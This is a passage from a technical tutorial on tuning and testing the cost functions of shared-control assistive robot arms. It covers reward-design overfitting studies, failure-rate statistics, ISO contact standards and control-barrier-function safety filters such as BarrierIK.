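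The repair that looked most promising in the one-dimensional example, a constant cost for goal inference, could move a failure in this way. With that cost, each small nudge forward as the user lines up a grasp at the near bottle counts as evidence for the far one. If the two bottles start out equally likely, three nudges of the size in that example raise the far bottle's probability to 86 percent, and the robot begins to pull the hand away from the near bottle just as the user is about to grasp it.

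A new search with the old simulated person would miss this failure, because that person steers through waypoints and never adjusts a grasp. The designer must identify which human behaviour the repair has made important and let the search vary it. The old archive can still provide starting points, as long as the search also starts from random scenarios so that it doesn't look only where the old robot performed poorly.

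### Overfitting by trial and error

A designer who keeps testing revisions on the same tests may end up with a function that suits only those tests. Booth, Knox and colleagues studied how this happens with learning agents in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). They used a version of Singh and colleagues' grid, in which the creature should spend as few of its 200 steps as possible hungry. The reward function had four values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

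Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 of these rewards by how well the resulting agents did at the real task, then repeated the ranking with different settings of the same learning algorithm. The agreement between rankings was only 0.04 to 0.12, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. When they compared different algorithms using 107 rewards, agreement ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. How well a reward worked in one setup was therefore a poor predictor of how well it would work in another.

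Thirty people with training in reinforcement learning, 17 of them doctoral students, had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. The makers of the ten best agents would get a $10 bonus. Participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average.

In the end, 53 percent of participants submitted a reward that did not describe the task, meaning that in at least one layout, maximising it did not produce the best possible behaviour. Many of these faults did not show in easy layouts. With food and water in adjacent corners, 83 percent of the rewards were valid, but with them in opposite corners, only 47 percent were. One participant gave the creature half a point for every step on which it was hungry but not thirsty. When the food was far away, the creature could earn the most by staying hungry but not thirsty.

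Overfitting was common too. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts, 15 (68 percent) had written another reward that did better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant tried a reward that kept the creature fed for about 28 steps per episode under one of these algorithms, but submitted one that kept it fed for 0.2 steps.

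The 68 percent figure rests on a loose definition. A gap of four steps per episode was enough to count, and the comparison did not account for the algorithm the participant had chosen. All the results come from a single grid world.

For shared control, the results on layouts matter more than those on algorithms, because a robot that plans from a written cost function has no learning algorithm for the function to overfit. The function can still overfit the simulated person, the planner's settings or the bottles' positions. Most participants (83 percent) chose numbers by asking how good each situation was in itself, and only 30 percent mentioned how reward adds up over time. The wrong-bottle failure involved a similar problem, since the linear part of the arm's cost looks sensible at any single position and causes trouble only when the robot adds up the costs to interpret a push.

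#### Checks that need no new runs

Later work has looked for cheaper ways to catch a bad reward. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, score a reward by how well it agrees with a person's comparisons of recorded runs. Without ties, the score is

(agreements − disagreements) / comparisons

so a reward that agrees with 17 of 20 comparisons scores 0.7. In a study with 11 practitioners, the score increased the success rate of picking a good reward by 41 percent, compared with seeing the reward functions alone.

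Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, gave 11 practitioners the harder task of tuning eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. Everyone saw the total reward of each recorded run, and six people also saw the score. Agents trained with these six people's weights landed on the pad in 63 percent of tests, compared with 20 percent for the other five. The difference was statistically significant in a one-sided test, but its true size is very uncertain because the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points.

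A designer could apply the same check to a revised cost function in seconds, but it would not have caught the wrong-bottle failure. A user who wants the far bottle prefers a run that reaches it to one that stops at the near bottle, and the faulty function already ranks the runs that way because an arm stuck away from the goal keeps accumulating cost. Comparing finished runs cannot reveal the fault, which was in how the robot used the function to interpret the joystick.

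### Keeping scenarios out of the tuning

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* checked that its ranking of the methods still held without the four tasks used to tune its own method, and again without any of the seven tasks used during development. Step 4 serves the same purpose, since testing the revised function on held-out scenarios should show whether it does well only on the scenarios used to develop it.

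An archive built by MAP-Elites contains many near-copies, because the algorithm makes new scenarios by slightly changing stored ones. If the designer splits the archive at random into tuning and held-out sets, almost every held-out table will closely resemble a tuning table, and the test will be too easy. Holding out whole regions of the grid is better, and using layouts from a different source is better still. The test should also include the hardest layouts, because many of the rewards in Booth and colleagues' study failed only on those. If the designer changes the function because of a held-out scenario, that scenario becomes tuning data and needs to be replaced in the test.

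The designer can also keep a measure of failure out of the cost function and use it only for testing. He and Dragan kept their seven checks for violations, such as collisions, out of the car's reward. They argued that breaking a rule is sometimes right, as when a driver brakes hard on seeing an accident, and that such checks cover only part of what people dislike. Tailgating, for example, passes all seven. For the arm, a designer might tune the cost function on completion time and contact force, then test how close the elbow comes to the user's head.

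None of this helps when the robot encounters a table unlike any used in development. He and Dragan acknowledge that their method works best when the development environments include everything the robot will encounter in use and that otherwise it may fail in ways nobody anticipated.

### How often will the robot fail?

Suppose the fresh search fills 1,500 cells and 90 of them hold time-outs. That 6 percent is a share of cells, not the rate at which the robot fails in reaches, because the search was designed to find failures, kept the worst run in each cell and gave rare combinations as much room as common ones. Almost perfectly straight steering, for example, has its own band of the grid, but the archive doesn't show how often real users steer that straight.

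To estimate a failure rate, the designer needs random runs drawn from expected use. If each run fails with probability p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 runs without a failure, the designer can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. For someone who makes 120 reaches a day, a rate at that bound would still mean a failure about every eight days. If one of the n runs fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and if two fail, to about 6.3/n.

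The bound applies to one version of the function, so the count of failure-free runs restarts after every revision. It also assumes that the runs are independent, which is doubtful when a few people each contribute many. If 12 people make 50 reaches each without a failure, the 600 runs suggest a failure rate below 0.5 percent. But if the failure depends on the person, for example if it affects only users with weak hands, the study has only 12 independent samples. By the same formula, up to 22 percent of users could be prone to it.

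#### Linking targeted tests to a rate

Random runs waste most of their time on easy cases. A designer can test difficult cases more often than they occur and correct for this afterwards with importance weights:

estimated rate = (1/n) · Σ p(x)/q(x), summed over the runs that fail

Here p(x) is the probability of scenario x in ordinary use, and q(x) is its probability in the test. In a hypothetical example, one bottle stands behind the other on 2 percent of tables, but the designer arranges 500 of 1,000 test runs that way.

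| Arrangement | Share in use | Share in test | Weight | Failures | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bottle behind the other | 2% | 50% | 0.04 | 100 | 4.00 |
| Any other | 98% | 50% | 1.96 | 1 | 1.96 |

The weighted failures add up to 5.96, so the estimated failure rate is about 0.6 percent, although 10.1 percent of the test runs failed. A third of the estimate comes from one run, which carries a large weight because it failed in a common arrangement that the test rarely samples. If that run had succeeded, the estimate would have been 0.4 percent.

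The calculation requires a model of how the robot will be used. If bottles actually stand behind each other on 10 percent of tables, the same test results imply a rate of 2.2 percent. To build an accurate model, the designer would have to survey real tables and record how real people steer.

The designer also has to know q, and every kind of failure that can occur in use must have some chance of appearing in the test. An archive doesn't meet these conditions. MAP-Elites bases each new scenario on those already stored, so there is no simple probability to put in the formula. A workable compromise is to use the archive to identify dangerous regions and then draw new scenarios at random, with known probabilities, both inside and outside them.

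### Testing with people

All these tests use a simulated person modeled before the cost function was revised. Fontaine and Nikolaidis based theirs on people in pilot studies, who were reacting to the robot as it behaved at the time.

A regular user may have learned to shove the joystick to get past the near bottle. If the revised robot also heads for the far bottle, the shove adds to the robot's own motion, and the hand moves faster than the user expects. The habit may fade after a few meals, so a short study could make a good revision look bad. A short study could also make a revision look better than it is, because a first session would probably not reveal over-trust. As the arm becomes more reliable, its user may watch it less closely and react late when it heads for a glass.

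In the 2026 user study by Belsare and colleagues, feedback about the inferred goal made the robot's estimates more accurate, presumably because people steered differently once they knew what the robot had inferred. Tests with a simulated person whose steering ignores the feedback could not have shown this improvement.

People may steer against a robot that performs better by the designer's measure, or prefer to steer alone, as the participant with quadriplegia in Zhou and colleagues' study did. Testers should therefore time the task, record how often each person steers against the robot, and ask about workload and preference. Each participant should use both the old and the revised function, in random order and without knowing which is which. Some participants should be regular users of the old function and others newcomers, since only the regular users will have habits from using it.

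The designer can arrange some tables to match the layouts of failure scenarios and let participants steer freely, as Fontaine and Nikolaidis proposed. Mixing these with ordinary tables keeps participants from expecting failures. The designer can then fit the simulated person to the new recordings and repeat the search, which may find failures that the old simulated person never triggered.

These studies can't show that a failure is rare. At half a minute each, 3,000 reaches would take 25 hours, and they would come from so few people that their independence would again be in doubt.

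### What safety standards ask

Published standards set requirements for contact between robots and people, but they do not cover all assistive arms. Both parts of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, have had new editions since February 2025. ISO (2025) excludes healthcare, aids for physically impaired people, service robots and consumer products from part 2, which covers complete robot installations, so part 2 does not apply to an arm that feeds someone at home.

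ISO 13482 is a closer fit. Its 2014 edition covers personal care robots, and a second edition will cover service robots more widely, including the conditions for physical contact with people. In June 2026 the second edition was still a final draft awaiting approval. ISO does not intend it for medical applications, so neither standard would cover an arm whose use counts as medical.

The contact limits come from ISO/TS 15066, *Robots and robotic devices*, a 2016 specification for industrial robots that work alongside people. Its protective methods include stopping the robot, slowing it or keeping it at a distance, and limiting its power and force. An annex gives limits for two types of contact. The consultancy IBF Solutions explains that quasi-static contact clamps a body part, while transient contact only pushes it aside. Pressure limits matter most for sharp edges, and force limits for broad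 surfaces. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 also contains such limits.

The ISO (2016) specification does not apply to non-industrial robots, although its principles can be useful for them. A designer who borrows its limits for an assistive arm has to consider who the user is. A factory worker can pull back from a light push, but if a user cannot move away from a spoon, the same push may clamp their head against the headrest. A spoon also concentrates force on a small area, so pressure may matter more than total force.

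The designer can measure contact force and pressure on the physical robot arm using methods published by ISO (2023), and needs to repeat the measurements after a revision that changes the arm's speed or route. They reveal peaks that a summed cost can hide, such as the 3 kilonewtons that one simulated robot applied to a patient's arm. But a robot arm that waits at the wrong bottle without pressing hard on anything would stay within every contact limit, so checking these limits cannot replace the search for failures.

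### When to stop

Many designers stop when they are satisfied. Participants in the lunar lander study could keep adjusting the weights until they were satisfied. The five without the score made 50 adjustments on average, but their rewards led to a successful landing in only 20 percent of tests.

Some designers stop revising a cost function when the gains are large enough or the budget runs out. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that tuning stopped when the latest configuration beat the starting point by more than 0.2 in benchmark score, although further search was expected to improve it more. This is a sensible way to end a search for improvements, but a robot can still be unsafe to use after a large improvement to a bad function.

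A designer might instead stop when a fresh search finds no new kind of failure. But a search can miss failures. Surrogate searches found some in a corner of the grid where MAP-Elites had found none. Running several searches with different algorithms, features and starting points makes the criterion stronger, but the searches still share one simulator and usually one model of the person.

Requiring a set number of clean random runs, such as 3,000, is more precise but easy to misuse. Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000. A set of 3,000 runs then has a 5 percent chance of containing no failures. If the designer makes 14 revisions that leave the failure rate unchanged and tests each on 3,000 new runs, the chance that at least one set is clean is about 51 percent. A designer who stopped at that set would accept a function no better than the others. To keep the chance of a clean set across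 all 14 attempts at 5 percent, the designer would have to plan for that many attempts in advance and require about 5,600 clean runs each time.

It is therefore best to settle the criterion before testing begins, including the number of attempts and when to give up on the cost function. If each repair creates another failure, the cause may be the planner or the rule that combines the two commands, which no choice of weights will fix. A function that meets the criterion may still need work later. According to He and Dragan, revision never ends for many systems because the robot keeps meeting unforeseen situations. The designer should keep logging both commands and the goal probabilities once the arm is in use, so that revision can restart at step 1 as soon as another failure occurs.

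## Limiting the robot at run time instead of repairing its cost

If a cost function gives collisions any finite weight, the robot will accept some risk of a collision when doing so saves enough time. Many engineers argue that a robot should never exceed a safety limit to save time, and that a separate rule should enforce this limit whatever the cost function contains.

*First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) makes this case for robots that learn. It is hard to set a penalty heavy enough to prevent harm but light enough to let the robot explore, so constraints are a more natural way to state a safety requirement. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) goes further and defines the robot's whole task with constraints, so nobody has to tune weights by hand.

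In theory, a penalty can do the same job as a limit. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) proved that for a system with fully predictable motion, any penalty on failure above some finite size makes the best behaviour both safe and as good at the task as a hard constraint would allow. However, a designer often cannot calculate how large the penalty must be, and a very large one can cause numerical problems or stop the robot from moving at all. In practice, the choice between a penalty and a limit depends on which one the designer can set correctly and check.

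### How a control barrier function works

The most common run-time limit uses a control barrier function, a number h that is zero or positive while the robot is within the limit and negative once it is outside. To keep a hand at least 5 centimetres from an obstacle, a designer can use

h = distance − 5

A second rule limits how fast h can shrink, here to 2h per second, so the hand has to slow down as it gets closer.

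| Distance from obstacle | h | What the rule allows |
|---|---|---|
| 15 cm | 10 | approach at up to 20 cm/s |
| 10 cm | 5 | approach at up to 10 cm/s |
| 7 cm | 2 | approach at up to 4 cm/s |
| 5 cm | 0 | no approach |
| 4 cm | −1 | retreat at 2 cm/s or faster |

If the hand always approaches as fast as the rule allows, h halves about every 0.35 seconds and never reaches zero. The factor of 2 determines how early the rule takes effect. With a factor of 10, the hand could approach at 50 cm/s from 10 centimetres away, but it would have to brake 25 times as hard.

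The safety filter applies this rule to each command before the arm carries it out. Among all the commands that satisfy the rule, it picks the one nearest to the command requested:

minimise |command − requested command|², subject to the rule

Suppose the hand is 10 centimetres from a glass directly ahead, and the requested command is 20 cm/s forward and 6 cm/s to the left. The filter reduces the forward speed to 10 cm/s and leaves the sideways speed at 6 cm/s. It would not change a request for 8 cm/s forward. These filters are attractive because a robot that starts within the limit stays within it, a guarantee stated in *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026).

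In *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026), a person remotely steered a real humanoid as it moved paper cups to a basket, and commanded its right hand toward an obstacle four times. The filter changed the motion each time, and the hand never hit the obstacle. This shows that the method can work on a real robot, but four attempts give little evidence of how often it fails.

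The guarantee holds only if the robot can carry out the filtered command. Massiani and colleagues point out that a robot can be in a state that is not yet a failure but from which failure is unavoidable. An arm moving at 100 cm/s that can brake at 200 cm/s² needs 25 centimetres to stop, so a limit based on distance alone would react too late. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, study cases in which no command satisfies both the safety limits and the limits of the motors. Disturbances also weaken the guarantee. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) guarantees only that a disturbed robot stays within a relaxed version of the limit.

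### BarrierIK: a limit after blending

Policy blending can turn two safe commands into one that causes a collision, so *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* applies its safety limit after blending. BarrierIK enforces the limit during inverse kinematics, the calculation that turns a desired hand position into joint angles. The program measures the distance from each obstacle to the closest part of the robot, so the limit covers the elbow as well as the hand.

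The study compared BarrierIK with a version that put obstacle avoidance in the cost as a penalty and a version that ignored obstacles. In simulation, with no person involved, an arm followed set paths 40 times for each of two tasks. In one task, the path led through a shelf and was designed to cut into its edges. In the other, the arm had to react to slowly moving obstacles. The table shows the average number of collisions.

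| Task | Obstacles ignored | Penalty in the cost | BarrierIK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelf | 44.1 | 19.3 | 16.8 |
| Moving obstacles | 13.4 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

BarrierIK did not clearly reduce the number of collisions compared with the penalty, but its collisions were shorter and shallower. Its limit is strict in theory, but collisions still occurred because the program updates the arm in separate steps and solves each step only approximately. The arm also moved less smoothly with BarrierIK. The study does not report results for a range of penalty weights, so the penalty version might have done better with a heavier one.

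Ten people then used a virtual reality headset and hand controllers to steer a simulated arm and put three cubes in a basket. They tried all three versions with and without the robot's assistance, which made six modes. A trial failed after three minutes or too many collisions. Most modes had a success rate of about 80 percent, but the penalty version with assistance did worse. Its completion times appeared shortest only because they left out failed trials.

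Assistance led to more collisions when the program ignored obstacles or only penalised them. BarrierIK's limit reduced collisions in the assisted modes, but steering alone with the same limit led to the fewest of all.

Some participants preferred BarrierIK with assistance, while others preferred the mode with no assistance and no obstacle avoidance. Assisted BarrierIK had the highest average rating for workload, control, assistance and safety combined, but none of the differences between modes was statistically significant. The abstract's claim of an overall preference for assisted BarrierIK is stronger than ten people's ratings can support.

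How a filter intervenes may explain some of these differences. In *Safety with Agency* (Lidard and colleagues, 2025), 83 people drove in a realistic racing simulator. One filter left drivers alone until the last possible moment and then took over completely. Another changed their steering and braking earlier and more gently. Drivers felt more in control and more comfortable with the gentle filter, and they were at least as safe. Compared with no filter, it made driving safer without reducing their sense of control.

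People may also want different settings for different hazards, such as an early, strong response near pedestrians and a weaker one near walls. In *Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control*, Zhang and Tron (2026) let users replay a recorded session of steering a flying robot and mark how strongly the controls should have pushed back, then fitted the barrier's settings to those marks. Their filter only applies a force to the user's hand, and the robot still carries out the user's command. The user keeps authority over the robot, but the filter can no longer guarantee safety because the user can overpower the force.

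### Limiting the operator's workload

A limit can apply to quantities other than distance. In *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*, Uzun and Yildiz (2026) keep a pilot's workload between an upper and a lower bound while an automatic system helps to control an aircraft's pitch. They define workload as the square of the pilot's command plus the square of its rate of change, so both large and rapid movements count. They include the lower bound because a pilot with too little to do may lose track of the situation.

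In an earlier method, Uzun and Yildiz calculated the bounds from the aircraft's actual motion. They found that this could lead to what they call safety drift, in which faulty assistance changes the motion, the bounds move with it, and the filter keeps permitting the fault.

The new method runs a model of the pilot flying the same manoeuvre without assistance, and sets the bounds around that model's workload. A fault in the assistance cannot move the bounds, because it cannot affect this model. Another barrier keeps the real aircraft close to the modelled one. The filter always has an allowed command, because switching the assistance off satisfies every limit.

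They tested this in a simulated F-16 with four faults. The table shows how the average tracking error (the gap between the intended and actual pitch) changed compared with a pilot flying alone.

| Assistance | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Working normally | −30.2% | −12.9% |
| Drifting steadily | +13.8% | +0.9% |
| Frozen at one command | +7.5% | −0.5% |
| Reversed | +61.9% | +11.1% |
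| Amplified 35 times | +76.7% | −13.3% |

The filter removed most of the harm from faults, but also more than half the benefit of assistance that worked. The pilot was simulated with a short formula, so the results do not show how a real pilot would react to intermittent assistance.

This method would be difficult to apply to the arm and the bottles. It requires the pilot's goal to be known, whereas the robot arm has to infer which bottle the person wants. It also assumes that the operator can manage alone. An assistive arm should reduce its user's workload far below the unassisted level, and a limit based on that level would remove the help the user needs most. Someone with weak hands gives small commands however hard they try, so the formula would calculate a low workload even when they are struggling.

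### Predicting failures that have no written limit

Failures such as a pen cap jamming or a spoon slipping are hard to write a barrier for. In *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on recordings of successful and failed attempts to steer two robot arms. The network scores each command by how likely it is to lead to success, and gives low scores to commands unlike those in the recordings. When the score drops, the control arms in the operator's hands become harder to move in the risky direction, but the operator can still override this resistance.

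Across ten tasks, such as folding a towel and scooping rice, this system succeeded in 394 of 400 trials. FACTR, an existing system that lets operators feel contact forces but does not predict failures, succeeded in 360. Some of the gain may come from other differences between the two systems. Zhou, Li and colleagues give no false-alarm rate, so it is unclear how often the arms resisted a movement that would have worked. They warn that the score may become unreliable with a new gripper or new materials.

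*ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) instead calls a person to take over. Its robots work alone, using a neural network trained to imitate people. A detector compares the run so far with 50 human demonstrations and raises an alarm if the run differs too much from all of them. The detector sets its threshold from successful runs. After an alarm, the robot returns to an earlier position, a person puts the objects back, and an idle operator takes control.

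Yu and colleagues report an average accuracy of nearly 95 percent over four tasks. They calculate accuracy by averaging the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone. Their more detailed results for two of the tasks are less impressive.

| Task | Failures caught | False alarms in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pouring marbles into a bowl | 97.8% | 8.7% |
| Hanging a mug on a holder | 78.0% | 17.5% |

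Even with perfect scores on the other two tasks, the average would be only 93.7 percent, so the headline figure probably comes from a different set of runs.

False alarms become a bigger problem as the robot improves. If a robot with the mug detector succeeded in 95 of 100 runs, the detector would catch about 4 of the 5 failures and interrupt about 17 successes. The detector also tends to raise an alarm when a step takes unusually long, so it would work badly for a user who rests during a meal. Its alarms can also come late, because it reacts only once the run has gone off course. Handing control to an idle remote operator is reasonable, but handing it to the person being fed may leave them with a task they cannot do.

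### Learning from what the limits catch

Each time a filter changes a command, it records a possible failure that did no harm. If the filter holds the arm back near the same glass at every meal, the cost function probably lacks a term for the glass. The designer can replay that situation in simulation as a failure scenario and revise the cost function.

A learning robot can use these corrections in training. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) describes subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the filter acts. The penalty can grow with the size of the correction, which measures how unsafe the requested command was. But in shared control, the unsafe part of the command may have come from the person. Penalising the robot for it could teach the robot to oppose its user, so the designer should run the filter on each party's command separately and penalise the robot only for corrections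 to its own.

When a robot learns by imitating people and has no written cost function, people's corrections can become training data. Yu and colleagues retrained their robots on the runs in which people had taken over. Over three rounds of testing, the average success rate rose by 25.9 percentage points and the share of human intervention fell by 23.3 points. Some failures remained because the robot misjudged a mug's rotation or how deeply it had gripped a cup, and more examples of good movement cannot fully correct such perception errors.

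Limits and penalties can also interfere with each other during training. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) examines a method that enforces limits by scaling down the reward after a violation. Suppose a step earns 1 for progress and loses 3 for using too much power, for a total of −2. If a violation halves the reward, the total becomes −1, so the robot gains by breaking the limit. The paper fixes this by making every reward term zero or positive, so that scaling down can never increase the total.

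### What a limit can get wrong

People who specify a run-time limit can leave things out, just as people who write a cost function can. The filter around the obstacle doesn't protect a glass that nobody listed, although a robot that plans cautiously under an uncertain objective might avoid it. Oh and colleagues describe the conditions under which a filter must keep a robot safe as a kind of social contract, because people have to agree on what counts as failure before anyone can calculate how to prevent it.

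The limit also depends on the sensors. If the camera can be wrong by 2 centimetres, a measured gap of 5 may really be 3, so the designer has to widen a 5-centimetre margin to 7. Uzun and Yildiz cite the Boeing 737 MAX, in which an automatic system acting on faulty sensor data repeatedly intervened against the pilots, with catastrophic results. The limit also has to account for movement. If a user's head is 10 centimetres from the hand and moving toward it at 20 cm/s, and the rule allows the gap to close at only 10 cm/s, the hand has to retreat at 10 cm/s. BarrierIK does not estimate how fast obstacles move, and a filter without that estimate would let the hand keep approaching.

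A limit can also block the task. A robot that must stay 5 centimetres from every object cannot grasp a bottle, and one that must stay that far from the face cannot feed a person. The designer could exempt the bottle the person wants, but the limit would then depend on the robot inferring the person's goal, and that inference may be wrong.

Stopping the hand can even make goal inference worse. In the one-dimensional example with the original cost function, a gentle push from 5 centimetres short of the near bottle multiplies that bottle's odds by about 1.5, even if the person wants the far one. If the filter treats the near bottle as an obstacle and holds the hand there, five such pushes raise the near bottle's probability from 50 to about 87 percent.

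A filter can also leave the arm stuck in a place neither the person nor the robot was steering toward. If they try to steer the arm around opposite sides of a post and their sideways commands cancel exactly, the filter prevents the collision, but the arm stops in front of the post. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) studies unwanted resting points like this one and endless loops. The designer still has to repair the planner or the rule that combines the commands.

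### Choosing between a limit and a cost

A limit is better than a cost term when the harm is serious, a sensor can measure how close the robot is to causing it, and the robot always has a safe command available. Contact force on a user's face meets the first two conditions, and usually the third if the arm can yield or back away. A cost term is better for time, effort and smoothness, because people want to make trade-offs among them and there is no sharp line between acceptable and unacceptable. A limit on an uncertain estimate, such as whether the user is uncomfortable, would stop the arm too often or too rarely.

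Clearance from the person usually needs both a run-time limit and a cost term. In the earlier example with speed and clearance, a minimum clearance of 2 prevents the large losses, but only a good cost term leads the robot to the best route, at a clearance of 4. If the weight on that term is wrong, the limit still restricts the damage.

The planner also needs to account for the filter, or it may keep choosing routes that the filter blocks. Including the filter's likely corrections in the plan helps the robot avoid those routes, and a cost that starts to rise well before the limit keeps the filter from acting often. If the filter still intervenes every day in ordinary use, the designer should treat this as a sign that the cost function or the limit needs revision.
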